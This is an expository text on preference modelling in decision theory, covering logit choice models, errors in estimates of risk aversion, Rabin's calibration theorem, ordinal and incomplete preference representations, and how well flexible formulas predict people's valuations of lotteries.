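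This follows from the formula, because dividing Pᵢ by Pⱼ cancels the denominator and leaves e^(Vᵢ − Vⱼ), which doesn't depend on any other option. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If the car and the blue bus start out equally popular, they must stay equally popular when the red bus is added.

The problem is that logit assumes independent errors. Someone who hates waiting at bus stops will hate it whatever the colour of the bus, so the errors for the two buses should rise and fall together. Logit instead draws a separate error for the red bus, which raises the chance that one of the buses is chosen over the car.

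*Nested logit* lets the analyst put similar options in a group, or nest, whose errors are correlated. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 measures how distinct the options in the nest are. With two identical buses in one nest and an equally attractive car outside it, the buses' combined share is 2^λ/(1 + 2^λ). This share is two-thirds when λ is 1, 59% when λ is 0.5, and close to a half when λ is close to 0, which is the right answer if the buses differ only in colour. The analyst can estimate λ from data, but she chooses the nests herself. If she gives a new tram its own nest, the model predicts that the tram will draw passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares, even if the tram is much more like a bus.

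*Mixed logit* lets tastes vary from person to person. Each person's choices still follow the logit formula, but the population's overall shares may not. Suppose V is two units higher for a bus than for a car among half the commuters, and two units lower among the other half. Before the repainting, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second take the bus, or half of all commuters. Afterwards, the figures are 94% and 21%, or 57% overall, whereas plain logit predicts 67%. If the gap in V were five units instead of two, the overall share would stay close to half.

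Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired, given the right variables and distribution of tastes. The added detail therefore removes the constraint in principle, but an analyst still has to assume a shape for the distribution, and that assumption has side effects too. For example, a normal distribution for how much people dislike high fares implies that some travellers would rather pay more.

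### Errors in utility and errors in taste

Economists also add random errors when they estimate risk aversion from choices between lotteries. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) shows that the usual method can predict that a more risk-averse person is more likely to choose the riskier lottery.

Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. A person with constant relative risk aversion γ prefers the gamble if γ is below about 0.19 and the $5 if it is higher. The chance of choosing the gamble should fall as γ rises. The table gives this chance under three ways of adding a logit error.

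| Risk aversion γ | Error added to expected utility | Error added to certainty equivalent in dollars | Error added to γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 4% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 2% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 2% | under 0.1% |

(The errors are in different units, so only the direction of change within a column matters.)

In the first column, the chance of choosing the gamble falls until γ reaches 0.75 and then rises back towards a half. This happens because the formula c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) changes the scale of utility as γ changes. Multiplying every utility by ten changes no preference, but it makes an error of fixed size matter a tenth as much. At a γ of 0.75, the $5 is 1.27 units of utility better than the gamble, and at a γ of 10 it is only 0.1 units better. The very risk-averse person would need a much better gamble to give up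 her $5, but the difference in utility is now small relative to the error, so the model predicts that she chooses almost at random.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that for every pair of lotteries in which one is riskier than the other, there is a level of risk aversion beyond which the predicted probability of choosing the riskier lottery rises with risk aversion. This holds whether the utility function has constant relative risk aversion or is exponential, and whatever distribution the independent errors follow. Raising the payoffs makes the problem worse, because it lowers that level towards the one at which the person is indifferent between the two lotteries.

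An analyst who infers tastes from choices can then get them wrong. In the example, someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have a γ of about 0.32 or of 2, and no value of γ fits someone who takes it only a tenth of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated risk aversion from an experiment with 253 people. The usual method gave an average γ of 0.66, and a method without the fault gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the two estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Models of patience have the same fault, but it barely changed the estimates there.

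Their remedy is a *random parameter model*, which applies the error to γ itself. A person with an average γ of 2 might act on 1.4 today and 2.3 tomorrow, and each time she takes whichever lottery is better for that γ. She need not feel any doubt about her tastes on either occasion. The chance that she takes the gamble is the chance that her γ falls below 0.19, which must shrink as her average γ rises.

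Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism but think it goes too far. They start with a risky lottery and add a little extra risk to its best results, leaving the worst result alone. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between the two lotteries, and a moderately risk-averse person prefers the original. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst result, which is the same in both, so she is nearly indifferent again and may reasonably choose almost at random. Keffert and Schweizer argue that the problem in such cases is the pair of lotteries being compared, and that no model should have to predict that people choose the safer one more and more often as risk aversion rises.

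They require a steady increase only when the strength of preference, measured in money, increases with risk aversion. Adding the error to certainty equivalents in dollars meets this requirement for exponential utility, and for any choice between a gamble and a sure sum, as the table's middle column shows. It can still fail badly for two risky lotteries under constant relative risk aversion. Another partial remedy is to estimate the size of the error separately for each person, so that it can shrink along with the utilities. When Keffert and Schweizer did this with the same experimental data, most estimates of risk aversion came close to those of the random parameter model. With a single error size for everyone, the estimates fell in a narrow range.

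The random parameter model has its own problem with dominated options. Machine D in the first section beats machine B at every level of risk aversion, so the model gives B a probability of zero. But people in experiments occasionally choose a dominated lottery, and a single such choice gives the whole data set a likelihood of zero. Analysts usually add a "tremble", a small fixed chance of choosing at random. This makes estimation possible with one extra parameter, but it treats large mistakes as being as likely as small ones.

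Adding random errors to utility allows for blunders, but it can make an indefensible choice more likely than a defensible one. For the cautious firm in the first section, machine A has a utility of 0.757, D has 0.7 and B has 0.6. If logit errors are large enough to make the firm buy B instead of A 17% of the time, they also make it buy B instead of D 27% of the time, because D's utility is closer to B's. Yet a manager could defend buying B over A but not over D.

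### A constraint without a formula

Hazelrigg's advice to avoid detailed preference models doesn't necessarily follow from these side effects, because a strange constraint can arise without any specific formula. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem with such a constraint, assuming only that a person maximises expected utility over her final wealth, dislikes risk, and turns down a particular small gamble however rich or poor she is.

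If someone who dislikes risk turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, the gain would add less utility than the loss would take away. The average dollar gained is therefore worth less than 100/110, or 10/11, of the average dollar lost. Because she dislikes risk, each dollar is worth no more to her than the one before it, so the dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth less than 10/11 of the dollar at the bottom.

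If she would turn the gamble down at every level of wealth, the same drop must occur over every $210. An extra dollar is then worth at most 39% of its value today once she is $2,100 richer, and less than 0.01% once she is $21,000 richer. These values shrink so fast that any gain, however large, is worth at most 2,310 of today's dollars in total. Losses become more painful at a similar rate, so losing $1,680 is as bad for her as losing about 2,400 of today's dollars. She must therefore turn down an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any amount of money. Rabin's tighter calculation brings the loss down to $1,000.

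The constraint comes from treating final wealth as the outcome. Losing $100 from a wealth of $50,000 then means having $49,900, so a single curve determines her attitudes to small gambles at different levels of wealth. A curve that bends enough to matter over $210 is almost flat a few thousand dollars further on. A more flexible form of utility function won't remove the constraint, because the proof covers every form.

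Some critics dispute the premise because an experiment usually observes each person at only one level of wealth, and she might accept the gamble if she were richer. This is a fair point about any particular person, but the premise doesn't have to hold at every level of wealth. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, quote a version whose premise covers only wealth below $300,000. With less than $290,000, she must then also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

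Rabin's explanation was that people judge gains and losses relative to their current wealth, and give losses more weight. Suppose a dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. The small gamble is then worth 110 − 200, which is negative, and the large one is worth 12,000,000 − 4,000, which is positive. The paradox disappears because the outcome is now a change in wealth. Economists disagree over whether this still counts as expected utility theory. The axioms don't require outcomes to be levels of wealth, but anyone who uses changes instead has to accept that the same final wealth can have different utilities depending on where the person started.

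Others keep wealth as the outcome and explain the refusals by how people treat probabilities, for example by saying that they give extra weight to the chance of the worse result. But Sadiraj shows in *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion* that explaining caution over small gambles this way can require extreme distortions of probability, which imply implausible caution elsewhere.

Mu and colleagues raise a difficulty for all of these replies. Most people's wealth is already uncertain because of their investments, health and jobs. The gamble affects someone's chance of ending up with at least $50,000 in two ways. Accepting it helps if she would have fallen short by up to $110 without it and she wins. It hurts if she would have cleared $50,000 by less than $100 without it and she loses. When her wealth is uncertain enough, it is about as likely to land on any dollar in the first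 range as on any dollar in the second. The first range is wider, so accepting improves her chance of reaching $50,000. The same is true for every other target. Accepting is therefore better for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever she thinks about risk, losses or probabilities, just as machine D is better than machine B.

The uncertainty needn't be large. If it follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but makes large losses more likely, a standard deviation of $1,997 is enough for the result to hold for the $100 and $110 gamble. By comparison, someone with $100,000 in an index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. The result depends on large losses being likely enough. With a normal distribution around a mean of $100,000, it requires a standard deviation of $10,498 and a floor below which her wealth can't fall.

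Yet people who plainly face such risks still refuse. In a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550. Mu and colleagues conclude that anyone who refuses under these conditions either prefers a dominated option or considers the gamble apart from the rest of her finances. Economists call the second habit *narrow framing*. A model that includes it can predict the refusals, but would be a poor basis for advice. Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that a person who frames narrowly, unless her utility function is exponential, will make some pairs of choices that, taken together, are worse than another pair she could have chosen.

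## Preferences as full and partial rankings

A modeller who distrusts formulas for preferences can instead record just which outcomes the decision maker prefers to which others. A complete ranking is the most demanding way to do this. Fraser (1994), in *Ordinal Preference Representations*, recommends rankings for models of negotiation and conflict. He points out that anyone can say whether she prefers coffee or tea, but most people would find it very hard to place the two drinks on a numerical scale.

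Numerical preferences are even harder to get when a model has several parties. A client has little reason to mislead her own analyst, but a negotiator often gains by hiding her preferences from the other side. Fraser thinks this is one reason game theorists have seldom modelled particular conflicts in detail. An analyst may still be able to tell what a rival government wants most without knowing how strongly it wants it.

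### Sixteen outcomes from four statements

Fraser's example is a deliberately simple model of the negotiations over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Mexico decides whether to open its energy sector to foreign investment and whether to open its financial sector. The US decides whether to invest and whether to apply political pressure. These four yes-or-no decisions produce 16 outcomes.

Fraser writes down Mexico's ranking in three ways. His *payoff representation* is a table of ranks, in which 16 marks the best outcome:

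| Mexico | US invests, no pressure | US invests, pressure | US stays out, no pressure | US stays out, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes both sectors | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Opens financial only | 15 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Opens energy only | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Opens both | 13 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The ranks look like utilities, but the scale is only ordinal.

A *preference vector* lists the outcomes from best to worst, writing each as a string of ones and zeros that shows who has done what. A *preference tree* replaces the list with a few statements in order of importance. Mexico's are:

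1. The US invests.
2. The US applies no pressure.
3. The energy sector stays closed.
4. The financial sector stays closed.

The investment statement puts the eight outcomes with investment above the eight without it. The pressure statement then splits each group of eight in half, and the other two statements split the groups further until every outcome has its own rank.

The saving is greater in larger models. Fraser also describes a model of the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh with six parties and ten decisions, which give 1,024 outcomes. Each party's vector has 1,024 entries, but its tree has ten statements. Fraser's computer program analysed the conflict in under half a second with trees and in almost four minutes with vectors.

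Rankings are enough to look for stable outcomes. In the simplest sense, due to John Nash, an outcome is stable if no party can reach one it prefers by changing only its own decisions. In Fraser's model, the US wants to invest if and only if the energy sector is open, and wants to apply pressure if and only if the financial sector is closed. Mexico prefers to keep both sectors closed whatever the US does. So the only stable outcome is that Mexico closes both, and the US stays out and applies pressure. Each side ranks this 13th out of 16. (Fraser's printed solution leaves out the pressure, which contradicts his own statement of what the US wants.)

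Fraser and K. W. Hipel devised a less short-sighted test, in which a party may hold back from a tempting move because another party would respond in a way that hurts it. The other party must want to make that response. Suppose Mexico has opened only its energy sector, and the US is investing and applying pressure. Mexico would like to close the sector again, but the US would then withdraw its investment, which matters more to Mexico than energy does, so Mexico leaves the sector open. Mexico ranks this outcome 7th and the US ranks it 5th.

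### What the tree takes for granted

Fraser's trees assume more than the decision maker has said, although he claims that ordinal preferences "make no assumptions beyond the information provided by the decision maker". The table gives 9 to the outcome in which Mexico opens both sectors and suffers political pressure but gets the investment. It gives 8 to the one in which the US doesn't invest but Mexico gets everything else it wants. These rankings imply that Mexico is willing to concede everything else in return for investment. A government could sincerely make all four statements, agree that investment is the most important, and still refuse that trade.

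The tree ranks these outcomes because "more important" here means more important than everything further down the list combined. Such a ranking is *lexicographic*, like alphabetical order, where later letters count only if the earlier ones are the same. Mexico's ranks equal 1, plus 8 for investment, 4 for no pressure, 2 for a closed energy sector and 1 for a closed financial sector. The tree thus gives the same ranking as a weighted sum, the formula Hazelrigg wanted to avoid, but with much less freedom in choosing the weights. Of the about 21 trillion ways to rank 16 outcomes without ties, only 384 come from a tree of four simple statements.

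Fraser allows more complicated statements, such as the conditional ones for the US, and with enough of them a tree can represent any ranking. But the list of statements then grows, and the tree loses its advantage over a vector. He believes people's preferences tend to be lexicographic anyway, though he offers no data.

He also says that ordinal preferences needn't be transitive, so someone could prefer coffee to tea, tea to cola and cola to coffee. None of his three representations can record those preferences, because numerical ranks, a list from best to worst and the branches of a tree all put the drinks in a single order.

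### Other things equal

Someone who says that a round table is better than a square one usually means that it is better if the two are alike in height, wood and price, not that any round table beats any square one. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) propose a way to record such "other things equal" preferences, including conditional ones. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, ranks one outcome above another only if a chain of these statements leads from one to the other.

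Read in this way, Mexico's four statements settle 65 of the 120 pairs of outcomes. One outcome beats another if it is at least as good for Mexico in all four respects and better in at least one. The statements don't settle whether investment with pressure is better than no investment and no pressure, because that depends on a trade-off Mexico hasn't mentioned. Larger models leave a larger share of pairs unsettled. Ten such statements settle only 11% of the pairs among 1,024 outcomes.

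A CP-net can still settle more than the speaker intended. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, other things equal, and wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. The CP-net ranks fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right one, because both dinners come with red wine and differ only in the soup. The diner seems to have left that comparison open. The CP-net ends up ranking all four possible dinners and giving the soup priority over the wine, although she never said that the soup mattered more.

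Statements of indifference are riskier. Suppose someone wants her shoes to match her belt and doesn't mind whether the belt is black or brown. She prefers a black belt with black shoes to a black belt with brown shoes, and a brown belt with brown shoes to a brown belt with black shoes. If she is also indifferent about the belt, other things equal, then the two outfits with brown shoes are equally good, and so are the two with black shoes. Together these statements imply that a black belt with black shoes is better than itself, so no ranking fits what she said. She meant that she is indifferent between the two matching outfits, not between the belts with the shoes held fixed.

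CP-nets are better suited to finding the best outcome than to comparing two given ones. If no attribute depends on itself through a loop of conditions, a computer can find the best outcome by setting each attribute in turn to its preferred level. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that comparing two arbitrary outcomes is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method is fast in every case.

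To settle more pairs, the decision maker has to say something about trade-offs. In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, McGeachie (2007) gives the example of a woman having her house painted, who can add statements such as "colour is five times as important as price". He takes this to mean that utility rises five times as fast with better colour as with better price. This requires a numerical scale for colour, so the model is no longer just a ranking, and changing the scale changes what "five times" means.

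### Lotteries and inspections

Even a complete ranking of outcomes doesn't determine most choices between lotteries, as the example of machines A and B showed. In a conflict, this rules out *mixed strategies*, a standard tool of game theory in which a party chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

Suppose an inspector can visit a factory or stay away, and the factory's owner can comply with the rules or cheat. The owner prefers undetected cheating to complying, and complying to being caught. The inspector wants to visit only if the owner is cheating. No pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. If the inspector always visits, the owner complies and the visits are wasted, but if the visits stop, the owner cheats.

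The standard solution is for the inspector to visit just often enough that the owner gains nothing by cheating. If the owner's utility is 1 for undetected cheating, 0 for being caught and u for complying, and the inspector visits with probability q, then cheating has an expected utility of 1 − q. Setting this equal to u gives q = 1 − u. The inspector needs to visit 10% of the time if u is 0.9, and 70% of the time if u is 0.3. An owner with either value of u ranks the outcomes in the same order, so the inspector can't work out how often to visit from the ranking alone.

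Fraser and Hipel's test does find stable outcomes here, and the owner complies in all of them. But it assumes that the inspector will notice cheating and respond. An inspector who can detect cheating only by visiting cannot respond this way.

### When some pairs have no ranking

A ranking may leave two options uncompared because the analyst hasn't asked about them or because the decision maker has no answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews methods for both situations. Some methods support a conclusion only if it holds for every complete ranking that fits what the decision maker has said, so asking her more questions can fill the gaps. Other methods leave gaps however much information she gives. For example, one option may be better on two criteria out of three but so much worse on the third that the method ranks neither option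 above the other.

Expected utility theory can also do without completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory that drops the axiom. His approach looks for a single utility function that agrees with whatever preferences the decision maker has. If she prefers one lottery to another, it must have the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility doesn't imply that she prefers it. (One of the theorems was false as stated. In a correction, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity condition.)

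Suppose the firm choosing between machines has two directors, and it prefers one machine to another only if both directors do. Machine A, which earns a certain 100, has a utility of 0.556 for the first director, who is risk-neutral, and 0.757 for the second, who has the cautious firm's risk tolerance. Machine B has a utility of 0.6 for both, so the directors disagree about A and B, and the firm has no preference between them. The directors also disagree about A and machine D, which has a 0.7 chance of earning 180, so the firm has no preference between those two either.

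Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Both directors prefer D to B. If the firm were indifferent between A and B, it would have to prefer D to A, because D is better than something just as good as A. But the firm still has no preference between D and A, so it isn't indifferent between A and B.

The average of the two directors' utility functions is one function that agrees with the firm's preferences. It gives 100 for certain a utility of about 0.656, and it ranks D above A and A above B. The firm can use it to pick a machine that no other machine beats, but anyone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the firm had a view about A.

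Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this by keeping all the utility functions. They represent the decision maker by a set U of functions, and the rule for comparing lotteries p and q is:

p is at least as good as q if and only if Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where Eₚ(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if and only if they satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity than usual. (They assume transitivity throughout, and the proof covers prizes such as sums of money between fixed limits.) Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested in 1944 that a theory along these lines was possible, but they never worked it out.

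Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Adding a third director who gave a guaranteed 100 a utility of 0.65 wouldn't change the firm's preferences, because her utility function would be a weighted average of the other two directors' functions, so she would share any preference they both hold. In general, two sets are equivalent if they generate the same functions through averaging, rescaling, adding constants and taking limits.

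The set can describe a single undecided person as well as a board. Other theorists have extended the idea to utilities that depend on the state of the world. A firm that must buy something despite a gap in its preferences can add a rule, such as minimizing its largest possible regret.

### What dominance settles

An analyst can use a set of utility functions without asking anyone for a number. If she knows only that the decision maker prefers more money to less, the set contains every utility function that rises with money. She can then rank machine D above machine B, because D has at least as high a chance of exceeding any given sum. Economists call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. *On preference imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015) describes an experiment that used several lotteries related in this way. A lottery that pays £40 with a 60% chance and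 £22 otherwise dominates one that pays £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise.

If the analyst also knows that the decision maker dislikes risk, she can discard the utility functions that favour it. One lottery is then at least as good as another if, for every target sum, its average shortfall below the target is no larger. This condition is called *second-order stochastic dominance*. Two more of the experiment's lotteries have the same average, £15.60. The first pays £18 with a 40% chance and otherwise £14, and the second pays £30 with a 40% chance and otherwise £6. For a target of £14, the average shortfall is zero for the first lottery and £4.80 for the second. The first does at least as well for every other target, so nobody who dislikes risk should prefer the second.

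The machine example shows how much each piece of information adds. Suppose the choice is between machine A, which earns 100 for certain, and a machine that earns 180 with some probability and nothing otherwise.

| What the analyst knows | Utility of a certain 100 | A is better if the chance of 180 is | The risky machine is better if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money is better | between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
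| Also, the firm dislikes risk | between 0.556 and 1 | below 0.556 | 1 |
| Also, utility is exponential with a risk tolerance of at least 100 | between 0.556 and 0.757 | below 0.556 | above 0.757 |
| The risk tolerance is exactly 100 | 0.757 | below 0.757 | above 0.757 |

Knowing only that a firm dislikes risk can justify buying the safe machine, but it can never justify buying the risky one, even if the chance of earning 180 is 99.9%. A firm could be so averse to earning zero that it would refuse even those odds. To recommend the risky machine, the analyst needs an upper limit on the firm's risk aversion. The choice about Machine B, with its chance of 0.6, remains undecided until the last row.

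### Ranking improvements

An analyst can decide between A and B without an exact risk tolerance. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022) uses a *preference system*, which combines a partial ranking of outcomes with a partial ranking of improvements. For example, the decision maker might say that going from 0 to 50 is a bigger improvement than going from 50 to 100. A utility function is compatible with the system if it agrees with both rankings. One option is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every compatible function. The paper also allows for a range of probabilities and shows that linear programming can check each comparison when there are finitely many outcomes and states.

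Suppose the firm considers going from 0 to 50 at least as big an improvement as going from 50 to 100, and going from 50 to 100 at least as big as going from 100 to 180. These three steps add up to a utility of 1, and the last is no larger than either of the others, so it can't be worth more than a third. A certain 100 therefore has a utility of at least two-thirds, more than B's 0.6. The firm can conclude that it should buy A just by ranking the three improvements, without assigning utilities to them.

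This argument uses one scale for both how big an improvement feels and attitudes to lotteries, but the two can differ. Someone might consider every extra 50 an equal improvement and still dislike gambling. The analyst can avoid the problem by asking about coin tosses instead. If the firm prefers a certain 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100, and a certain 100 to an even chance of 50 or 180, the utility of 100 must again be at least two-thirds. Both questions are about lotteries, so the answers apply directly to the choice of machine.

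Jansen and colleagues also let the analyst require that every strict preference correspond to at least a minimum difference in utility. A larger minimum leaves fewer compatible utility functions and so settles more choices, but some of those results then come from the analyst's assumption. Suppose she knows only that the firm prefers 180 to 100 and 100 to 0. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a minimum difference of 0.1 keeps the utility of a certain 100 at or below 0.9. A 95% chance of 180 then beats a certain 100, although the firm has said nothing about risk.

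### Ranges instead of exact values

Cubitt and colleagues tested whether people have exact values to give. They analysed answers from 79 participants, each of whom valued about half of 33 lotteries. Participants compared each lottery with a column of guaranteed sums 50p apart. For each sum, they could say they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. On average, 87% of participants reported being unsure over some range, and the figure was at least 61% for every lottery.

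The ranges varied sensibly with the gap between the prizes. The average range was £1 for the lottery paying £18 or £14 and £6.55 for the one paying £30 or £6, about a quarter of the gap in each case. Even a 99% chance of £22.50 had an average range of £2.80. Valuing the same lottery again didn't make the ranges systematically narrower or wider, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain them.

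The experimenters paid people according to their choices but couldn't reward them for reporting their doubts accurately, so some may have used the "not sure" column only because it was there. But wider ranges were associated with more variation in the values people gave when they faced the same lottery twice, and those values affected their payment. This suggests that the doubts were real. Cubitt and colleagues also found little link between the ranges and well-known violations of expected utility theory, so imprecision doesn't appear to be the main cause of those violations.

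A seminar abstract, *Imprecise Preferences and Beliefs in Simple Games*, reports similar doubts in situations with more than one party. The vast majority of players said that their preferences and beliefs about the other player were imprecise to some degree. Players with more precise preferences and beliefs were more likely to choose the best response to what they expected the other player to do. This casts some doubt on Fraser's view that people can readily rank options even when they can't supply numbers, though the abstract doesn't give the size of these effects.

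Other evidence for incompleteness comes from asking the same question in different ways. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study of two plans for a polluted beach, one that would clean it completely for $750,000 a year and one that would clean it partially for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% picked the complete clean-up. They asked another 170 people to name a figure that would make the two plans equally good, and inferred from the answers which plan each person preferred. By this method, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

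Random mistakes can't easily explain such a large and predictable difference. Cailloux and Destercke assume that a real preference shouldn't change with the way someone asks about it, so they conclude that people often lack a clear preference between options like these. But each method on its own still produced an answer from everyone. A researcher who only wants to predict choices could assume a complete ranking for them and ignore the matching task, as some psychologists do. An adviser can't ignore the difference so easily, because she has to decide which of the two answers to follow.

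Bayrak and Hey (2020), in *Understanding Preference Imprecision*, note that researchers use "preference imprecision" to mean several things, including vagueness, incompleteness and randomness. These differences affect what a model should contain. Someone whose tastes vary from day to day may still have a complete ranking each day, while someone who can't compare two options may give the same hesitant answer every time. One proposed test of whether a person can't compare the options is whether she would pay a small sum to postpone the decision.

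People who are unsure can still choose if they have to. Cubitt and colleagues required every participant to mark the point at which she would switch from the lottery to the money, even if it fell within the range of sums where she was unsure. The average switching point was significantly below the middle of that range for 10 of the 33 lotteries, and significantly above it for only one. In those ten cases, participants on average chose the money over more than half of the range. An analyst who saw only the switching points might attribute these choices entirely to dislike of risk, when some of the effect could have come from not knowing what the lottery was worth.

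## Whether more detail predicts choices better

A partial ranking often leaves a choice open, so it predicts less than a formula does. Researchers who want to forecast choices usually use a formula and add parameters to it. They argue that people's preferences are complicated, that a richer formula can match them more closely than a simple one, and that researchers can use data on past choices to find the right version of the richer formula. If all of this is true, a more detailed preference model should forecast new choices better. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people say what lotteries are worth to them.

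### How much is left to explain

The average error of a model is hard to interpret because some of it may be unavoidable. Two people can value the same lottery differently, and a model that uses only the prizes and probabilities has to make the same prediction for both. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model's error with the lowest error anyone could achieve using the same information:

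completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

E_naive is the error of a crude rule, here that a lottery is worth its mean. E_model is the error of the fitted model. E_best is the error of predicting each lottery's value from the average answer that other participants gave for it. All three errors are measured on answers held back from the fitting.

Their data are 8,906 valuations by 179 students in Zurich of 50 lotteries with two possible prizes, half of them gains and half losses.

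| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the lottery | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility with a one-parameter curve | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer for the same lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

*Cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, values gains and losses separately and replaces each probability p with a weight. The version here uses

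w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

At the fitted values δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 5% chance counts as about 10% and a 95% chance as about 70%. A utility curve over money can't produce this pattern, so the added detail helped.

The score for expected utility may be too low. As printed, the formula uses a lottery's average utility as its predicted value in money, without converting utility back into money. With the fitted exponent of 0.98, it would value a guaranteed 100 at about 91. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) do make this conversion in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, and prospect theory still predicts better than expected utility. They compared both theories with a *random forest*, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Across 44 groups of participants, expected utility's typical error was 21% larger than the forest's, and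 prospect theory's was 6% larger.

The Zurich figures also show that a better formula could add little to prospect theory, which leaves only 5% of the predictable variation unexplained. Even the best possible rule that uses only prizes and probabilities has 63% of the naive rule's error, because the students disagreed with one another or answered inconsistently. To reduce the error further, an analyst would need to know something about each student, such as how he or she valued other lotteries.

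Fudenberg and colleagues warn that the 95% applies to their own data, in which every lottery has just two outcomes. Peterson and colleagues (2021) found more room for improvement in what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They wrote decision theories as neural networks, so that a computer could learn the shape of a theory's curves by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce prediction error, without assuming a power function or any other formula in advance. The method reproduced several known features of risky choice and produced a new model that predicted better than existing theories. A commentary quoted by the NOMIS Foundation welcomed the approach because dozens of theories were competing, with little agreement about which was best.

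### What a flexible formula rules out

Adding parameters to a formula never worsens its best fit to the data used to estimate it, because the analyst can set the extra parameters to reproduce the simpler formula. A close fit may therefore show only that the formula is flexible.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that unrestricted utility functions can fit almost any behaviour. No single ranking fits someone who takes coffee over tea, tea over cola and cola over coffee. But an analyst could treat "coffee when the alternative was tea" and "coffee when the alternative was cola" as different outcomes, then assign a utility of 1 to everything the person chose and 0 to everything they turned down. This function fits the observed choices perfectly, but it doesn't predict whether the person would choose coffee or juice.

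Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form*, measure a model's flexibility by fitting it to randomly generated data. For each data set, they assign random values to the 25 Zurich lotteries over gains, requiring only that each value lie between the lottery's two prizes and that better lotteries get higher values. They then divide the model's error by the error of the naive rule. The average of this ratio over 100 data sets is the model's *restrictiveness*. A score of 0 means the model can reproduce any permitted behaviour, and a score of 1 means it does no better than the naive rule.

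| What the analyst can adjust | Completeness on real answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curve for money (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |
| Curve for money and one weighting parameter | 84% | 0.43 |
| Two weighting parameters | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curve for money and two weighting parameters | 95% | 0.29 |

The full version of prospect theory captures 95% of the predictable variation in people's real answers, but it would also capture about 71% in random ones. Much of its fit, though not all, therefore comes from its flexibility.

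The table also shows that counting parameters is a poor way to measure detail. The two versions with two parameters differ on both scores, and the one that adjusts only the probability weights does better on both. Adding a curve for money to that version raises its completeness by four percentage points and cuts its restrictiveness from 0.49 to 0.29. (These calculations also leave utility unconverted, which may affect how useful the curve appears.)

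Restrictiveness depends on which invented data the analyst considers possible. When Fudenberg, Gao and Liang varied their random distribution slightly, the score for full prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. They regard this as stable, but the range is wider than the gap between some scores in the table. Restrictiveness also depends on the lotteries. The same theory scored 0.50 on a set of lotteries with three possible prizes, so data from more complicated lotteries would test it harder.

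### Two curves through the same answers

Even if a formula is flexible enough to describe someone's preferences, her choices may not reveal which version of it is correct. Suppose the cautious firm from the machine example says that an even chance of earning 100 or nothing is worth 38. Exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 100 gives this answer, and so does the power function x^0.716. But if the analyst uses them to predict what the firm would pay for an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, the exponential function gives 69 and the power function gives 380.

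This is a problem of *identification*, in which different utility functions fit the same choices, so the choices can't show which is right. Asking about other chances of earning 100 would help very little. For a 25% chance, the two functions predict 17 and 14, and for a 75% chance they predict 64 and 67. Slightly careless answers could hide such small differences. A single question about a prize of 1,000 would be enough to tell which function is right.

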